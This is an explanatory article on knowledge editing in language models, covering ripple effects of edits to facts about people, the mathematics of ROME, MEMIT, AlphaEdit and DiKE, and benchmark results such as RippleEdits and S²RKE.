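# Ripple effects of editing facts about people, and whether a language model's knowledge of people is separable

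## What is a ripple effect, and what could it show about knowledge of people?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. In training it learns many facts about the world, many of them about people. A knowledge edit is a deliberate change to one of those facts after training, and a ripple effect is any change in other facts that the edit requires or causes. Researchers measure ripple effects mainly to check whether edits leave a model consistent. The measurements are also relevant to how a model stores its knowledge of a person, and so to whether that knowledge could be removed, or left out of training, without harming the rest of the model.

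*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, which he never was. Several other answers should then change. Asked about Carminowe's siblings, the model should now answer "Prince", since being a sibling goes both ways. The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's. Carminowe should also be named as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded that label, and as a sibling of Prince when a question uses Prince's full name. The edit should not change the model's answer about who Prince's mother is, or remove the singer Tyka Nelson as his sister.

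It is less clear whether Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues hold her fixed in this example, but one of their rules for generating test questions makes siblings share a mother. By that rule, Prince's mother would have to change to Carminowe's. Real families don't settle the matter, since Prince had only one full sibling, Tyka, and the two of them had seven half-siblings. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe this as a problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Every score for ripple effects therefore rests on someone's decision about which facts depend on which. That decision is safe for a symmetric relation or a second name, but much less so for a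 mother.

### Facts as triples, people as nodes

A language model consists of weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions are good. It has no list of facts that an editor could open and correct, and we can see the facts it holds only in the answers it produces. To test whether a model holds a fact, researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as "The sibling of Prince is", and check how it continues.

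To keep track of many facts, researchers write each one as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson). A collection of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which each person, place or thing is a node and each triple is an arrow from one node to another, labelled with the relation. Arrows run from Prince to his parents and to Minneapolis, where he was born, and an arrow labelled "founder" runs to him from Paisley Park Records. "The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" is a path of two arrows through Prince, so an edit to his siblings changes the answer to a question that doesn't include his name.

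Cohen and colleagues use this notation to define the ripple effect. Let K be the graph of triples that represents a model's knowledge, and let δ be an edit that replaces the triple (e, r, o) with (e, r, o*). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete for K to match the world after the edit. The size of that set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city would also have to change, while adding a sibling for Prince has a more local effect.

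The graph describes a model's answers, not how the weights store them, so two facts that are adjacent in the graph may be stored far apart in the model.

### Propagation, collateral change and entanglement

Propagation is the wanted part of a ripple, in which facts that follow from the edit change with it. Collateral change is the unwanted part, in which facts that should have stayed the same also change. Researchers use "ripple effect" for either one. Cohen and colleagues use it for the changes that should follow from an edit. Wang, Gu and colleagues use it only for the damage, which they want editing methods to eliminate completely (*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, 2024).

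*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both whether dependent facts change correctly after an edit and whether protected facts stay the same. Its positive ripple rate is the share of dependent facts that take their correct new value. Its negative ripple rate is the share of protected facts that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. A perfect edit would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. On GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, five editing methods averaged a positive rate of 62.5% and a negative rate of 64.7%. The protected facts were closely related to the edited one, and most were about the same subject, so the negative rate is little evidence about how an edit affects the rest of the model's knowledge.

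A higher propagation rate did not always come with a higher damage rate. GLAME had the most propagation (68.2%) and the least damage (54.5%), while AlphaEdit had the second-most propagation (66.8%) and the most damage (71.2%).

Entanglement is overlap in how a model encodes two facts, so that changing one tends to change the other. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measure it before anyone edits anything. They feed the model a prompt for each fact, record the vector (a long list of numbers) that the prompt produces at one intermediate layer, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

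CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

A score near 1 means the two facts point in almost the same direction inside the model, and a score near 0 means they have little in common there. Huang and colleagues also compare gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights that would make a given answer more likely. If the gradients for two facts point the same way, adjusting the weights to make one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. Neither measure directly compares what the facts mean. Baser and colleagues illustrate the danger with an edit to a political fact that changes a model's answer about music.

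### Three scales of separability

One body of knowledge is separable from another if it can change, disappear or stay out of a model while the other remains intact. For knowledge of people, the question of separability arises at three scales.

The smallest question about separability is whether an edit can change one fact about a person without changing that person's other facts. For example, an edit might change a model's knowledge of Prince's siblings but leave its knowledge of his mother, birthplace and record label intact. The same problem applies to any subject. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives the example of the United States, whose president's name and capital's name are often "deeply entangled" in a model, although neither depends on the other.

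A different test is whether a model could lose everything it knows about one person, such as Prince, and keep what it knows about other people, such as his sister Tyka Nelson or another funk musician of the 1980s. Even the graph has no clean border between Prince and Nelson, because the triple that records them as siblings is a fact about both.

The broadest comparison is between knowledge of people and general knowledge. A model might contain no information about particular individuals and still have information about what a sibling is, what a record label does and where Minneapolis is. Some knowledge is hard to place in either category. The Minneapolis sound is a style of music, but Prince pioneered it, so an account of it that omits him is missing a lot.

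The result of editing a single fact about a person doesn't show whether all of a model's knowledge of that person can be removed. If a model held all its facts about Prince in one tight bundle, editing one would disturb the others and the edit would test poorly, but removing the whole bundle might still be easy. Conversely, a model might let an editor change one birthplace cleanly, yet spread its knowledge of a person so widely that no one could find it all.

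Removing knowledge after training also differs from never learning it, because removal starts from weights that training has already shaped around the person. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) counts a method as unlearning only to the extent that it brings the model close to one trained on the same data minus the part to be forgotten. A model trained that way may still know something about the person. If every biography of Prince were deleted from the training data, for example, the model could still learn about him from articles about his sister.

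Refusing to answer does not meet that standard either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, from suppression methods, which act on its outputs. A model that refuses every question about Prince may hold as much information about him as before. Removal experiments are also limited evidence about what a model would be like if it had never learned the facts. A failed removal may show only that training had already linked the facts together, a difficulty that a model without those facts does not have. However, a model that never saw the texts might lack general knowledge that came with them.

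Whether a language model's knowledge of people is separable matters to people who want their data erased and to some designers who would rather a system never learned much about humans. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that rights such as rectification and erasure extend to AI models that do not count as anonymous, though exercising them there raises "unprecedented difficulties". In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons for caution about advanced AI that relies on models of people, though they meant models of human values and thinking more than biographical facts.

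### What a test result would suggest

If the facts that depend on an edit keep their old values, this suggests that the model holds them too separately. For example, an edit may change "Prince's siblings" but not "Carminowe's siblings". If facts that should stay the same change, this suggests that the model holds them too closely together. Either result may have another explanation, usually something about the method or the test.

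| Test result | What it would suggest | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent facts change and the others stay | Closeness inside the model matches logical connection | The test covered only easy cases |
| Dependent facts keep their old values | The model holds the facts too separately | The edit changed the answer to one question and little else |
| Facts that should stay the same change | The model holds the facts too closely together | The method altered the weights more than it needed to |
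| Both failures occur at once | Closeness inside the model does not match logical connection | The method was both too narrow and too blunt |
| A person's facts go, while other people and general knowledge stay | Knowledge of that person is separable | The method suppressed answers and left the knowledge in the weights |

An edit can propagate even if a model stores its facts separately. A model could answer the question about the label founder's siblings by first finding the founder and then looking up his siblings. It would need only one stored fact about those siblings, and correcting that fact would change every answer that depends on it. Propagation fails when the model keeps the derived fact as an extra copy, or when it cannot chain the two steps. If the model returns the old answer after the edit, that suggests it keeps separate copies, while a nonsensical answer suggests that the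 edit damaged the model.

The fourth row may seem contradictory, since it has the same model holding facts too separately and too closely. It stops being so once closeness and logical connection come apart, and a little algebra from Huang and colleagues explains how. Treat the edited layer of the model as a table of numbers that turns an input vector k into an output. An edit adds a change Δ to the table, chosen so that the input for the edited fact, kᵢ, produces the desired shift rᵢ in the output. The input for any other fact, kₙ, splits into a part that points along kᵢ and a remainder e at right angles to it:

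kₙ = a·kᵢ + e, and therefore Δkₙ = a·rᵢ + Δe

The number a measures how closely the two inputs align, not whether one fact follows from the other. A fact with a large a receives a share of the shift whether or not it should, and a dependent fact with an a near zero may receive almost nothing. "The mother of Prince" has the same subject as the edited fact, so its input could easily lie close to the edited one. "The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe" has a different subject, so its input could lie far away. The edit would then disturb the fact about the mother and fail to update the fact about the sibling.

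Closeness does not guarantee propagation either. The edit pushes a neighbouring fact towards "Nicholas Carminowe", the answer that suits the edited fact, but the question about professions needs a push towards Carminowe's occupation. The GPT-J results fit this account. Collateral change rose steadily as the protected facts lay closer to the edit. Propagation was highest at moderate closeness and could fall at high closeness, where neighbouring facts needed different new values. Huang and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations because they sorted edits by closeness rather than varying it.

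But a mismatch between closeness and logic cannot be the whole explanation. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial graph of 2,048 entities arranged in rings. The model's internal vectors formed the same rings, so closeness did follow the structure of the facts. The model could also infer relations that the training data never stated directly, with 94% to 99% accuracy. However, correcting a single fact that it had learned wrongly lowered accuracy on unrelated facts by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers attribute this fragility to the "entangled, compressed" way in which such models store facts. Their model had only two layers and never saw ordinary language, but editing the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained on real text, broke up a ring in the same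 way.

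## How is one fact about a person changed inside a model, and why do the person's other facts move with it?

To change what a model has stored about Prince's siblings, an editor must find the weights that matter for that fact among billions of others. In the best-known family of methods, called locate-then-edit, researchers find the part of the model that contributes most to recalling facts, then calculate a small change to its weights that produces the new answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked out both stages in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They named their editing method ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing.

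### Finding the layers that respond to a name

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds an output that it computes from that token's vector alone. A token's vector therefore never reflects the words after it.

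Causal tracing measures how much each of these vectors matters for recalling a fact. The researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the last run, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the answer depends on the model's internal state.

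Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that came from the MLPs, whose outputs at the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there, but the peak at the name was a new finding.

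Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers work as a lookup. In their account, these MLPs take an input that encodes the subject and output properties of that subject, and attention in later layers copies the relevant properties to the end of the sentence. Researchers dispute whether tracing finds where a fact is stored, but ROME relies on the lookup hypothesis either way.

### Writing a new value

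Each MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's vector into a key vector k. The second, W, turns the key into the MLP's output, the value v = Wk. ROME changes only W, and only in one layer.

Suppose an editor wants to make Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince in the model. The editor needs a key that represents Prince, so they put 50 random openings of two to ten tokens before the name "Prince", run these texts through the model, and average the keys at the last token of the name. This average is the subject key, k*. None of the texts has to mention siblings.

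The editor then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "The sibling of Prince is" with "Nicholas Carminowe" when v* replaces the MLP's output at Prince's name. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Prince is a", to preserve its general representation of him. It does not penalise changes in the model's answers about his mother or his birthplace.

Finally, the editor changes W so that the key k* returns the value v*:

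W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

- W and W′ are the table before and after the edit.
- Wk* is the old value for Prince, so v* − Wk* is the shift that the edit needs there.
- C summarises the keys that the layer usually handles. It is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, up to a constant that cancels out of the formula. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is therefore a single number, while a column times a row, as in the numerator, gives a whole table.

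Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, because the fraction becomes 1 and the old value cancels. Of all the tables that return v* for k*, W′ changes the outputs for the layer's other keys least, measured by total squared error.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For nearby subjects, which share the edited subject's original answer and should keep it, the model gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before editing.

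"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit. So the edit did not affect Millikan, but it changed Curie's colleagues and discoveries. Some of that is reasonable, since a medical Curie would probably have worked with doctors, but the edit did not mention a vaccine. CounterFact was unlikely to catch such changes because it has only 1.1 edits per subject on average and its checks for damage test other subjects.

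### How the edit reaches other keys

The formula also gives the effect on any other key, k′. Multiply both tables by k′ and subtract:

W′k′ − Wk′ = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The last part is a single number, the share s. Every other key shifts by s times the edited key's shift, so an edit to Prince's siblings can only give the facts about his mother and birthplace more or less of the change that suits his siblings.

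In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and all keys have length 1. Then s is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A key with a cosine of 0.9 to the edited key receives 90% of the shift, and a key at right angles to it receives none.

A real C changes these shares because it discounts directions that many keys have in common. If a layer handles just two keys, (3, 1) for Prince and (3, −1) for Tyka Nelson, their cosine is 0.8, so with the identity matrix an edit to Prince would pass 80% of its shift to Nelson. But the average of kkᵀ over these two keys is the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, which makes the formula's numerator 9/9 − 1 = 0. The edit then leaves Nelson's value unchanged, because C discounts the large first number that the keys share and keeps the second, which differs between them.

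Real layers handle far more keys than their vectors have entries, so C cannot remove every overlap. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated the share for many pairs of facts in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most shares were close to zero, but some were much larger. Bigger models had smaller overlaps. A tiny share matters little after one edit, but each new edit adds its own shift at every key, and Hu and colleagues argue that this accumulation makes models break down after long runs of edits.

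### Why facts about one person are the most exposed

C can separate Prince from Nelson only because their keys differ. If k′ equals k*, the numerator and denominator of s are equal and the share is 100%, whatever C contains.

Prompts about different facts of one person usually produce the same key at the person's name. In "Prince's mother is" and "Prince's birthplace is", the name comes before the relation, so the model has processed the same text when it reaches "Prince" and computes the same key there in every layer. An edit to the fact about his siblings therefore adds its full shift at his name in both prompts. When the relation comes first, as in "The mother of Prince is", the vector at "Prince" can already reflect the word "mother", so the key can differ.

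*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers took 100 facts, attached them all to the name John Smith, and calculated the average distance between the keys. With the name first, the distance was 0. With the relation first, as in "The name of the mother of John Smith is", it was 10.5. Keys for 100 different people were about 26 apart in both forms. Putting the relation first therefore gives one person's facts somewhat different keys, but they remain much closer together than the keys for different people.

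The shift lands at Prince's name, and later layers combine it with whatever the sentence goes on to ask, so even a full share of the shift need not turn every answer about him into "Nicholas Carminowe". The answer to a question about his mother depends on how those layers use the shifted vector. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) traced how ROME and MEMIT, a later method based on ROME, produce the new answer. It found that the edited layers contributed only modestly and that most of the effect came from attention in later layers, which contributed far more to the answer than it had in the unedited model. If those layers respond so strongly to the edited name, they may also change the answers to other questions about the same person.

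### Other ways to make an edit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands at once. ROME requires each new key to return exactly its new value, while MEMIT looks for the table with the smallest total error over the new and old facts together. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first calculates the total change that the subject's vector needs by layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the new answer in 21.0% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts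 was 0.9%.

Editing more layers does not avoid the shared key, because each of those layers computes the same key for every fact that begins with Prince's name. The layers do not divide his facts between them either. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that a fact's share of the change has the same direction in every layer and differs only in size.

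Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put a stricter limit on the change. ROME and MEMIT weigh the disturbance to old keys against other goals, while AlphaEdit confines each update to directions that the old keys barely use. It estimates the old keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and builds a projection matrix P that reduces them almost to zero. If the update is ΔP instead of Δ, then any key k with Pk = 0 keeps its value:

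(W + ΔP)k = Wk + Δ(Pk) = Wk

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, AlphaEdit had succeeded on 98.9% of them and MEMIT on 65.7%. On nearby subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model.

The projection protects the fact about Prince's mother no better than C does. If P reduced Prince's key to zero, the edit could not change anything about him. If part of the key survives, the edit acts through that part, and every fact with the same key receives the whole shift.

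MEND, the method of *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small helper networks to produce the edit instead of using a formula for the new weights. An ordinary training step on a new fact changes a layer's weights by δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the direction in which its output should move. This weight change affects the output for another input u′ in proportion to uᵀu′, so ordinary training spills over to other inputs much as ROME does. MEND's helper networks adjust u and δ before applying them. According to *PropMEND* (2025), each example used to train the helpers contains a fact to insert, a related question and an unrelated fact. The helpers change the gradient for the inserted fact, apply it to the model, and improve according to how the edited model performs.

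With good training, the helpers could learn to limit the spillover. But they learn on one set of weights, so MEND gets worse as edits pile up and the weights drift, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023). In the Curie test, MEND also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

An in-context edit states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it lasts only as long as the prompt. For example, the prompt may begin "The capital of France is Rome" and then ask for the capital of France. *LMEnt* (2025) tested such edits on models with searchable training data and found that they succeeded most often when the subject and the original answer rarely appeared together in that data. After about one pass through the data, strong associations had become hard to override. An in-context edit might therefore work more easily for an obscure person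 than for Prince, whose name and hits appear together in many texts.

### Editing several facts about one person

Updating a model's knowledge of a person often requires changing more than one fact. Someone who moves to a new country, for example, may also have a new employer and address. Making several edits is hard when they share a key. After one ROME edit, Prince's key returns a value that encodes his new sibling. A second edit, to his profession, makes the same key return a different value, and the first edit is lost unless the new value also encodes the sibling.

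Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a benchmark called S²RKE to test this. It contains 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, including 5,706 edits to 592 people (about 9.6 each), whereas CounterFact has at most four edits for any subject. They first ran a pilot on GPT-J, using MEMIT to edit facts from CounterFact. They kept the total number of edits fixed and made one, two or three per subject. The more edits each subject received, the worse the edits worked, while accuracy on neighbouring subjects and general fluency hardly changed.

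In the main experiment they compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, repeating each comparison 30 times. They tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, making the edits one after another or, where the method allowed it, all together. The score combined whether the edit worked, whether it also worked on reworded prompts, and whether neighbouring subjects were left unchanged. When all the edits were to one subject, ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) lost a large part of their scores. The other methods, which include MEND and fine-tuning (ordinary further training), lost little, but they had generally scored lower to begin with.

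Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits were erasing earlier ones by comparing two sequences of edits. The first and last edits had the same subject in one sequence and different subjects in the other. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. They also compared keys directly, using MEMIT on GPT-J. Two facts about the same subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first of the two edits succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. These scores cover buildings, organisations and places as well as people, but the explanation depends only on the shared name.

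Dong and colleagues inserted all 100 of their John Smith facts at once, and then inserted the same relations and answers under 100 different names. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the facts with different names, but on only 27% to 38% with one name. Two facts about John Smith were enough to cause a sharp drop, and with ten, fewer than half of the edits worked. Fine-tuning was not very successful, but it did about as well with one name (67% on Llama 3 8B) as with a hundred (73%). This suggests that models probably can hold many new facts about one person.

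The arithmetic explains most of MEMIT's failure. Suppose two facts about John Smith have the same key but need different values, v₁ and v₂. The layer can return only one value for that key. If the only aim is to minimise total squared error, the best choice is the average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may express neither fact well. With 100 facts, the average is even further from the value each one needs.

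MEMIT-Merge tries to avoid this by grouping the facts about each subject and searching for a single value that makes the model give all the new answers. It raised the success rate for the 100 John Smith facts to between 51% and 71%. MEMIT scored 98% to 100% on facts about other subjects, which the edits should leave alone, when all its edits concerned John Smith, but 82% to 93% when they concerned 100 people. Dong and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the failure of the John Smith edits, which had barely changed the model.

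Even the edits that MEMIT-Merge makes successfully are fragile. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that models could repeat the new facts in the wording of the edit but often failed when the same fact came up in a question or an instruction. They studied 200 cases from S²RKE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much noise each edit's new value could tolerate before the model lost the new answer. The average was about 92.9 when the value carried one fact and 23.3 when it carried several. A different wording moved the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the average that combined edits could tolerate.

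The key had changed very little, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 between different wordings of one fact. Liu and colleagues attribute the movement to C, whose inverse greatly enlarges small differences in directions where keys rarely vary. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut the movement to 17.4. They argue this is safe because the keys of different subjects were already almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.04. Under the simple version of the spillover formula, these subjects would receive about 4% of each other's shifts, though Hu and colleagues' work suggests that even small shares add up over many edits.

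### Separating facts that share a key

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients for different facts about the same subject are nearly at right angles, with cosines between about 0.04 and 0.08. So facts that share a key need quite different changes to the value. This suggests that an editing method might separate them by controlling the direction of the shift, even though its size at the shared key is fixed.

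DiKE, the method in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, does something like this. It trains a network to split a subject's vector into two parts, one for the fact under edit and one for the subject's other facts. During training, each part has to produce its own facts when it replaces the original vector, and the two parts together have to rebuild that vector. An edit then changes only the part for the target fact. The new weights are

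W′ = W + (W₃ᵀW₃ + E)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is a MEMIT update, E is the identity matrix, and W₃ is the table of weights that extracts the part for the other facts. The extra factor multiplies Δ from the left, so it changes the output, not the key. "Prince's mother is" still receives a full share of the shift, but the factor shrinks the shift in the directions that W₃ uses for his other facts, so less of it should affect the answer about his mother.

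The researchers tested DiKE on a new benchmark, FINE-KED, which asks for other facts about the edited subject, such as a person's birthplace or children. They also ran CounterFact's test on nearby subjects. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The two columns use different questions and scoring, so the useful comparison is between each method and the unedited model in the same column.

| Method | Other facts about the edited subject (%) | Facts about nearby subjects (%) |
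|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 65.2 | 36.0 |
| ROME | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| DiKE | 70.6 | 82.8 |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did most of their damage to other facts about the edited subject. ROME lost about 28 percentage points on those facts and fewer than 9 on nearby subjects. This would be expected from the subject key, since ROME and its successors concentrate their changes on one name. Fine-tuning and MEND lost much more on nearby subjects than on the edited subject. DiKE did best on both measures, but it still lost about 10 points on the edited subject's other facts. On GPT-J it lost 16, from 87.6% to 71.3%, while ROME lost 37.

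Editors can also list facts that must stay the same. For an edit to the US president, the method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds the country's capital, currency, language and continent to the calculation as facts to preserve. In a similar test in the DiKE paper, giving MEMIT several of the subject's other facts as extra constraints raised its score on Llama 3 8B from 61.5% to 66.3%, still below DiKE's. Someone has to choose those facts for each edit, and a person has many that no one will think to list. When the keys are identical, the constraints also require one value to serve several purposes, as in MEMIT-Merge.

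DiKE needs no such list once its network is trained, and very few of the test subjects appeared in its training data, so it seems to have learned something general about how a model arranges a subject's facts. With two, four or eight simultaneous edits to the same subject, DiKE still succeeded on nearly all of them in most settings, while ROME's performance fell sharply. These results suggest that facts about one subject are partly separable in the values, even when they share the same key.

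## When one fact about a person changes, are the facts that depend on it updated?

Some are updated, but many are not. After a successful edit to its weights, a model usually gives the new fact even when a question refers to the person by another name. It does much worse on facts that follow from the edit, such as the profession of a person's sibling when the edit has changed who that sibling is. On these questions, it often gives neither the old answer nor the new one.

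To measure whether dependent facts are updated, researchers have to decide in advance which facts depend on an edit and what their new values should be. Cohen and colleagues did this for thousands of edits in RippleEdits, a benchmark they released in 2023 that other researchers were still using in 2026.

### Six kinds of question about one edit

RippleEdits has six types of test question, all about facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in the knowledge graph. The table shows each type for the edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

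| Test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
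| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The first four types test propagation, and the last two test for collateral change.

Both compositionality tests need the edited fact and one other fact. They differ in which comes first. Suppose the edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o*), and r′ is some other relation. Then the two tests use these chains:

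- Compositionality I: (e, r, o*) and (o*, r′, z*) together give z*.
- Compositionality II: (e′, r′, e) and (e, r, o*) together give o*.

The first chain starts from the edited fact, that Carminowe is Prince's sibling, and the model then has to retrieve Carminowe's profession. In the second, the model has to identify Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can use the edited fact.

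For logical generalisation, the researchers wrote by hand a list of the relations that depend on each relation in the benchmark, and rules for finding their new values. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. The benchmark assumes that any relation not on the list should stay the same, and uses it in the relation specificity test. So if the researchers left out a real dependency, a model would be penalised for updating that fact correctly. The doubtful case of Prince's mother shows how easily this could happen with family relations.

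### Choosing the edits

Cohen and colleagues took three groups of facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The first contains 2,000 recent facts, which Wikidata editors changed in the 250 days after July 2022. These edits are true and simulate updating an outdated model. The second contains 1,000 random facts about subjects ranging from obscure to well documented. The third contains 1,000 facts about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The groups add up to 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000.

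The edits to random and popular subjects are false. The researchers made them by replacing the true object with another object of the same relation, so a person replaces a person and a city replaces a city. For example, one edit makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the spouse of Bill Gates.

The benchmark uses 54 relations, each with a sentence template that turns a triple into a question. It covers places and organisations as well as people, and the published scores combine them. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, divided very unevenly among the six tests. For popular subjects, there are nearly eight relation specificity questions per edit on average, but only one preservation question for every two edits.

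The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found that all of them made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. The check covered whether the subject, relation and object were of matching types, which would rule out a question about the capital of Hillary Clinton. It did not establish that each expected answer follows from its edit.

Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues removed every edit that had failed and every question that relied on facts the model could not produce before the edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for instance, they ask about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name that woman's children. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to result from a failed edit or a fact the model lacked.

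For GPT-J, the filter kept an average of 801 of the 2,000 recent edits, with 33% of their questions, and 760 of the 1,000 popular edits, with 76% of theirs. Since each model was scored on its own selection, comparisons between models are only approximate.

### What the models of 2019 to 2023 did

The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and GPT-NeoX, which have between 1.5 and 20 billion weights. Across the six tests, weight edits averaged between 38% and 66%. Each test counts equally, so these averages are raised by one easy test, subject aliasing, on which no combination of model and method scored below 86.8%. ROME's high score on that test is a little surprising, because ROME computes its key at the last token of a name, and "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" end differently.

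Accuracy was generally lower on the tests other than subject aliasing, and it varied greatly. For example, when Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, it scored 53.8% for logical generalisation on random subjects and 5.5% on popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects are harder because each fact about them has more facts depending on it. In Wikidata, the popular subjects had about 115 facts on average, and the random ones had 13. An edit to a fact about a famous person may therefore leave the model wrong about nearly all the facts that logically follow from it. However, models were better at keeping the other correct answers to the edited question, such as Prince's real siblings, when the subject was popular.

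The three editing methods also failed in different places. The table gives their accuracy on GPT-2, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Method | Logical generalisation (%) | Compositionality I (%) | Compositionality II (%) | Relation specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

MEND did best on logical generalisation and worst on both tests that combine two facts. The last column covers facts that should not have changed. The model answered all of those questions correctly before the edit, but got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards with every method. So the edits failed to update many facts that depended on them, and also altered most of the facts that should have stayed the same.

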